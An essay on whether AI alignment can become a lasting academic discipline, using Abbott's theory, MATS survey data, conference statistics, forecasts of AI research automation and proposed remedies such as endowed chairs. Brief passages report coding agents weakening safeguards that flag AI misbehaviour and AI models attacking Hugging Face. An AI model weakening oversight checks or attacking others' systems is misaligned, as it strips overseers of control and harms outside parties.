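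The field may be less open than it looks. In the analysis of MATS admissions, references from AI safety organizations were the kind most strongly associated with selection. A newcomer can't easily get one without first working with someone in the field, just as an anthropologist can't easily get a letter from a historian. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited the program with improving their research skills, but 30 mentioned a stronger resume, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. Alumni who were doing well were probably more likely to respond.

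Kidd says that MATS gives its fellows credibility but not formal accreditation. This works while the field is small, because an employer can know fifty mentors well enough to tell which ones praise everybody, but not a thousand. Some people MATS interviewed want mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. If enough fellowships used the same form, alignment would have something close to a degree.

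The worry about standards is mainly about independence. Some employers told MATS that three months is too short to tell who can direct their own research and who does well only under close supervision. A PhD student has several years to choose a bad problem, discover that it is bad and find a better one. Kidd said that people with research experience do much better at MATS, and that staying in academia through a PhD is a strong option for many. Long training is also more likely than a summer program to produce the senior researchers employers can't find.

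AI may make this more important. The employers expected that within two to five years, as AI systems took over the work of carrying out other people's ideas, they would need fewer junior people for that work and more people who could decide what is worth doing. They thought this judgment was perhaps the hardest skill to teach. If they are right, the tasks fellows now learn from could disappear before anyone has found another way to train supervisors.

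The worry that alignment researchers forget earlier work is harder to test. Departments make students learn things that are no longer fashionable, through examinations and through the review of earlier work that usually begins a dissertation. Kidd acknowledged that MATS puts little emphasis on breadth of knowledge when it selects fellows and that this might be a weakness, although fellows attend seminars and mix with people from other projects. A fellow with twelve weeks to produce a result has little time to read everything people tried in 2019. Nobody seems to have measured whether alignment researchers repeat old work more often than other scientists do.

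Many people do both a fellowship and a PhD. Some alumni told MATS that they had gone back to their PhDs with ideas from the program, and Bo and colleagues found that 68 percent of the safety and ethics researchers they surveyed had a PhD or were working on one. That survey reached mostly academics, so the share in companies could be much lower. For people with a doctorate, a fellowship is more like a short postdoc in a new field. Their doctorates come from computer science, mathematics, physics and other established disciplines.

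## What Abbott's argument predicts for alignment

Abbott argued that a university field lasts if it controls the faculty lines its newcomers need and has undergraduates to justify them. He did not write about AI alignment, so any prediction about it extends his argument. Because alignment has neither faculty lines nor a major of its own, its researchers work in positions that other people control, and the field's future depends on who those people are.

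Abbott's argument predicts that alignment will become a specialty of computer science if its supporters are mostly computer scientists. If several disciplines lend it professors and none takes it over, it should remain between disciplines. If its supporters are mostly companies and foundations, it should fade when they leave.

Abbott's argument allows two other outcomes. Universities could create alignment departments, and with them the academic labor market the field lacks. Abbott's claim is also only about faculty jobs, so it doesn't rule out employers outside universities sustaining alignment as a profession, as they have sustained operations research.

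Abbott's argument predicts that one of the first three outcomes will occur, but it is compatible with all five, so almost anything that happens to alignment could be made to fit it. It firmly rules out only a university field of alignment that trains and places its own successors for decades without departments. To make the prediction easier to test, the table gives each outcome a sign and a result that would count against it, neither of which comes from Abbott.

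| Outcome | Sign | Result that would count against it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption by computer science | Computer science departments hire in alignment as one of their usual specialties | Most new alignment professors join other departments | Fast growth at machine learning conferences |
| Interstitial field | Alignment programs last for decades with borrowed professors | The programs close, or one discipline supplies nearly everyone | Many programs, nearly all of them young |
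| Fading | Jobs decline for several years after a large patron leaves | The field loses a large patron and soon recovers | Jobs still increasing; the field recovered from the loss of FTX |
| Departments of its own | Universities open alignment departments that hire one another's PhDs | The new departments mainly hire computer scientists | Almost no sign |
| Profession sustained by employers | Unrelated employers keep hiring through a bad year for AI | Most jobs disappear when one or two companies cut back | Several kinds of employer, but with connected finances |

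More than one of these could happen. Computer scientists might absorb the work on training methods while government institutes keep employing people to test models, and the most theoretical questions might lose their funding.

### The signs so far

Absorption into machine learning is the furthest along. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The share of papers on AI safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4 percent in 2025 (about 1,290). Silva's category is wider than alignment, since it also covers work on preventing misuse. Still, acceptance on this scale means the subject is no longer foreign to machine learning.

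Conferences don't hire anyone, though, and a separate field with no conferences of its own could use another field's for years. Job advertisements would be better evidence. If departments replaced departing alignment professors with other alignment professors, the specialty would have a settled place in computer science. Too few alignment professors have left so far to tell whether departments will do this.

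The recent history of AI degrees suggests that alignment departments are a long way off. In *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 569 American institutions and found 73 undergraduate AI majors in April 2026, up from 62 at the end of January. They looked only at computing departments and schools, so they could have missed AI majors elsewhere. But even AI, which attracts far more students than alignment, is evidently expanding as a program within computing.

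These majors also differ a great deal. The specific AI courses that every student must take total from 3 to 42 credits, out of about 120 for a bachelor's degree. If AI has no standard curriculum yet, a standard alignment curriculum is probably further off. More than a third of the majors require a course on AI ethics, which some alignment researchers could teach, but they would do so as members of a computing department.

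As an interstitial field, alignment would need people who connect its disciplines, and research on AI safety and AI ethics suggests that such people are scarce. Roytburg and Miller found that just 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two areas. When they removed the 400 best-connected of 4,564 authors from their data, the share of collaborations that stayed within one area rose from 83 to 91 percent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 95 percent of the papers they examined as "disengagement," meaning that the papers ignore the other side's concerns. These figures are better evidence about AI safety as a whole than about alignment, whose own specialists may know each other well.

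Alignment shows little sign of fading so far. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracks. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, transfers from other work and the aftermath of its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. The figure roughly measures where researchers put their effort and doesn't count all the hours they worked.

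This also supports the idea that employers can sustain a profession, but only a little, because a company that has just had an embarrassing accident has an unusually strong reason to spend on safety. The earlier cases suggest that a field needs several independent employers with a lasting reason to pay, and one year of growth at one company can't establish either. What companies do in their first really bad year will be much better evidence.

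### How far the comparison holds

Abbott explained why an established set of departments stays in place, but alignment is so young that its lack of departments tells us little. Roytburg and Miller trace its technical agenda to the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, but Purdue did not open its computer science department until 1962. Someone who applied Abbott's argument to computing in 1955 would have wrongly predicted that mathematics and electrical engineering would absorb it.

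Another difficulty is that Abbott wrote about American universities. Britain employs dozens of alignment researchers in a government institute, and a government that wanted university positions in alignment could pay for them directly. In such a country, a few political decisions might give a field its place or take it away, without hundreds of colleges having to agree.

More importantly, many alignment researchers have never wanted a faculty job, so Abbott's mechanism affects them only indirectly. AI companies don't need universities to have alignment departments, but they hire people trained in other departments. If computer science departments lost interest in alignment, within a few years fewer applicants to these companies would know anything about it. The effect might be modest, since companies could train people themselves or rely on fellowships.

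Whether people in 2040 judge that AI safety has survived will also depend on what they count as part of the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a simple definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Under that definition, AI safety includes much of AI ethics and parts of law, and no single discipline could easily absorb it. Alignment in the narrower sense is mostly about how to train and test models, which computer scientists can take over without learning another discipline.

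These difficulties weaken one part of the prediction more than the other. The claim that universities will not sustain a separate field of alignment without departments is still fairly strong, because it concerns the institutions that Abbott studied. The claim that alignment will fade when patrons leave is weaker, because it depends on how companies, donors and governments behave, which Abbott's argument barely covers.

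### When absorption is a success

Researchers who want AI systems to behave well may not care whether alignment survives as a separate field. Every machine learning student learns to set aside some data for testing a model, and this practice doesn't need its own department. If students learned to check models for deception just as routinely, alignment would have achieved much of its purpose.

Part of this has already happened. Training models on people's ratings of their answers was once a specialty of a few researchers, several of them concerned with alignment. It is now a normal step in building a chatbot. Companies adopted it quickly because it also made their products better. They will be more reluctant to adopt methods that make a model safer but slower or less popular.

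The kind of institution that absorbs alignment researchers also matters. A researcher could count as absorbed in either a computer science department or a product team at an AI company. The department can grant tenure, and with it the freedom to pursue a question for twenty years. The product team can put a good method to use within weeks, but its members have little reason to continue with a question once the product works.

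The questions most at risk are those that neither computer scientists nor companies would miss. One group of them is agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents. A typical problem is whether a system that pursues a goal as well as it can would let people switch it off. In Silva's data, the number of agent foundations papers went from about six in 2020 to about eight in 2025, but their share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent because the total grew so much. Much of the work on agent foundations never appears at these conferences.

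The small share of research on agent foundations can still hurt its theorists in hiring. Only eight of about 1,290 recent papers are on the subject, so a department with one position in AI safety will almost certainly hire someone who works on something else. Theorists may have more success with mathematicians. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to work on open problems that they can attempt with the tools they already have. It also lists mentoring programs, institutes, a conference and funders, most of which are not university departments. A mathematics professor could work on these problems without changing jobs, but the next person in the position might not continue the work.

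Silva's own concern is people the field overlooks. Of the 2,182 safety papers in the data, 8 mention race and none makes it central. Only 11 percent mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Some of this contrast comes from the method, which gave each paper a single label and included discrimination in the definition of ethics. A paper about racial bias would normally count as ethics, even if it had a lot to do with safety.

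Silva also found that researchers relied on automated measurements in 94 percent of the safety papers, a result that is harder to explain away. These measurements are quick and cheap, and they suit machine learning conferences, where authors usually need to show that a method beats earlier ones. But a chatbot that gradually makes a lonely person more dependent on it could do well on every automated test. Researchers would have to observe people for months to detect this dependence, and a discipline that rewards quick comparisons gives few of them a reason to do it.

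There may be some questions that no employer wants to pay anyone to study. An AI company is unlikely to fund a serious study of whether its most profitable model is too dangerous to sell. Outsiders who attempt such questions depend on the company's cooperation. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up development at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could still publish a conclusion, but other outsiders could not fully check it.

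Universities have traditionally offered some protection here. Brint and colleagues describe the basic disciplines as giving scholars some autonomy from the market and the state. Chesterman and Loy similarly define academic authority as the ability to make knowledge credible and open to challenge, independently of concentrated power. If university computer science absorbed alignment, the field would keep at least some of that independence, but researchers might not use it, since departments overlook things too. Jacobs discusses Campbell's complaint about gaps between departments, which Campbell blamed on "the ethnocentrism of disciplines."

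### When AI does the research

Abbott assumed that people do the research. If AI systems can do most of it, a field might produce knowledge without producing many careers. Three publications from the fall of 2026 bear on this possibility but measure quite different things.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. In October, agents finished 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and they may have become better at choosing. Success also varies with the kind of work. EconoTimes gives estimates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

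OpenAI also asked 101 people how much the agents were worth to them. The median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and respondents didn't have to choose whom to cut. But a manager who really made this trade would probably start with junior staff, because their tasks are the easiest to delegate. Alignment researchers learn the skills they need for senior roles in those junior jobs.

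The researchers were less impressed with the agents' judgment. The Rundown AI reports that they said people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, but that an agent helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. If that researcher is right, the division of labor in which people choose what to study and machines do the research may not last long enough to build a career on.

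In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict when people will stop being necessary for AI research. Their milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher," which a company reaches when it would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

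The forecast combines several simple projections with the forecasters' judgment, and its biggest source is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. Their models had predicted progress that was too slow, but such a large error is also a reason not to rely heavily on the forecast's exact year.

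*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed the expectations of 268 graduate students and postdocs, mostly in the United States, in September and early October. Almost 70 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports from the survey's charts that only 9 percent had become more likely to stay, 76 percent expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job, and 77 percent felt less motivated to do research.

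The survey reached people through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Respondents reported whether their chance of staying had fallen, so a drop from 90 to 85 percent counts the same as a drop from 90 to 10. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check, and nobody knows yet how many of the respondents will leave.

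Even so, departments may not be enough to keep a field going. Mathematics has everything Abbott's mechanism requires, including a major and plenty of calculus to teach. Its departments can keep advertising positions for as long as students need calculus, but they can't make a talented 25-year-old want to spend a career on research that a machine might finish first. A mathematics department could therefore remain secure as a place to teach while its research declined.

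Alignment has no such teaching to support its positions, so automation threatens them more directly. A foundation that pays for ten researchers can compare their output with what the same money would buy in computing. One mathematician in the survey imagined a university choosing between a postdoc for $40,000 a year and AI use worth $2,000. Alignment funders could face that choice sooner, because few of their researchers have tenure and hardly any teach.

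Automation might also help the field by making it easier to revive an abandoned topic. When a small specialty dies out today, the people who understood it retire, and a newcomer may need years to recover what they knew. An AI agent that has read all of their papers could shorten this to weeks, if someone still wants the topic's questions answered. Losing a generation of researchers would then do less lasting damage than Abbott's argument implies.

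Automation could also increase the need for people who check results. On October 6, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can confirm many proofs by computer, but no program can confirm that a new training method has made a model honest.

Checking is especially important in alignment because the AI systems that do the research may have the same faults the research is meant to find. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI. A company that let such agents run its alignment research would need people outside the process who understood the work well enough to catch such changes. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher,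 and call for a pause or much slower development. So human careers in alignment may last longer than careers in many other kinds of AI research, if companies are willing to pay for that caution.

The forecasts matter here mainly because Abbott's mechanism takes decades. If AI systems surpass human researchers in 2027, the field will depend on the people it already has, and it will hardly matter whether alignment would have had departments by 2050. If progress is slower, or governments impose a long pause, today's choices about professorships and degrees will matter a great deal.

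### What could supply the missing parts

Several reforms would give alignment some of what a discipline gets from its departments. The times in the table are rough estimates, except for the one to two years that Muzny and colleagues say a university can take to approve a new degree.

| Remedy | What it supplies | Time to take effect | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowed chairs | Faculty lines reserved for the subject | 1–3 years | The subject stays fixed after research has moved on |
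| Joint appointments | Part of a faculty line | About 1 year | Small for the university, larger for the professor |
| A degree | Students and a common credential | 6–7 years until the first PhDs graduate | A fixed curriculum |
| Independent institutes | Long-term jobs and control of the agenda | 1–2 years | Small if the institute can change topics |
| A professional qualification | An agreed standard of competence | Probably 5 years or more | Large, because tests go out of date |
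| Leaving the field as it is | Nothing | None | None |

Few of these have public advocates in alignment. Chesterman and Loy want universities to act as independent checks on companies, which is close to the case for institutes. Some of MATS's interviewees want a standard evaluation of fellows, which would be a first step toward a qualification. Roytburg and Miller propose shared research programs and conferences for safety and ethics. Nobody seems to have published a detailed case for alignment chairs, joint appointments or a separate alignment degree, so the arguments about them here are inferences from other fields.

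An endowed chair addresses the problem that Abbott's argument most directly identifies. A donor gives a university enough money to pay a professor indefinitely, and the agreement can require that professor to work on alignment. When the professor retires, the department would then be unable to use the money to hire a database researcher instead. Universities usually spend 4 to 5 percent of an endowment each year, so $5 million provides $200,000 to $250,000 a year, about enough for one professor's salary and benefits. Chairs at twenty universities would cost $100 million, nearly as much as philanthropists gave to all of AI safety in 2024.

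The computer science department would still choose the professor and decide, perhaps loosely, what counts as "alignment." Twenty chairs would also be too few to create a job market by themselves, since a position would open only about every eighteen months if each professor stayed for thirty years. The chairs would do more to keep people working on unpopular questions than to employ the field's graduates.

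Joint appointments are cheaper and quicker. A university could share a professor between computer science and philosophy, or with a government institute that has access to unreleased models. The professor gains colleagues and data that no single employer could offer, but has two sets of meetings and possibly two tenure committees with different ideas of good work. If one department controls the whole position, a joint appointment adds little to the kind of labor market that Abbott argues stabilizes a discipline, because that department will choose the successor.

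A degree in alignment would supply students, the half of Abbott's mechanism that the field lacks most. But a university that approved one in 2028 would produce its first PhDs around 2033, later than the forecasters expect AI to overtake human researchers. If there is a 50 percent chance that AI will do nearly all alignment research by then, the degree's expected value as research training is cut in half.

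A degree also helps only if someone hires its graduates, and even departments in its own field may not. Some international affairs departments mostly hire people from other fields. Monson and Kenyon say interdisciplinary majors are vulnerable to cuts, and cite a theory that programs are stronger when they rely less on other departments' courses and professors. An alignment major made up of computer science and philosophy courses would therefore probably be weak. Most universities would find it easier to offer a concentration, a set of courses within an existing major. Muzny and colleagues found 118 of these in AI, and suggest they may face fewer administrative barriers than a new degree. A concentration in alignment could start sooner, but computer science would get the credit for its students.

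Independent institutes could study questions that companies avoid and employ people for longer than a typical grant lasts. Fifty researchers at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year. Paying for this permanently would take an endowment of about $220 million, which only a few donors could afford. Most existing nonprofits rely on grants instead.

An institute would also need legal control over its own hiring, which the Future of Humanity Institute did not have. Even then, it usually could not award degrees, so it would still rely on universities to train its staff. It could also do little about a company's latest model without access, which a law or a contract would have to provide.

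A professional qualification would help employers judge applicants whose mentors they don't know. It would matter more if only qualified people could approve a powerful model for release, because companies would then have to employ them even when alignment was out of fashion. Genetic toxicologists benefited from a similar requirement when governments made companies test chemicals for mutations.

The danger of a licensing exam is that people would study for the test. An exam written in 2022 would have covered little of what an alignment researcher does in 2026, and a committee that updates its questions every five years would always be behind. A licensing requirement could also shut out talented people with unconventional backgrounds, whom fellowships now admit. *What Is AI Safety?* points out that a discipline's boundaries influence who counts as an expert in public debate, especially once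 journals, funders and departments adopt them. A license would strengthen those boundaries further while researchers still disagree about whether AI ethics belongs inside them.

Leaving the field as it is has more advantages than Abbott's argument suggests. Researchers can change topics in a month, and funders can support a promising person without waiting for a university committee. If the forecasts for 2027 are even roughly right, speed matters more than permanence. The risk is that several funders leave at once. Funders could reduce this risk without building a new institution by giving longer grants that end in different years, so that one bad year would not leave every alignment nonprofit without money.
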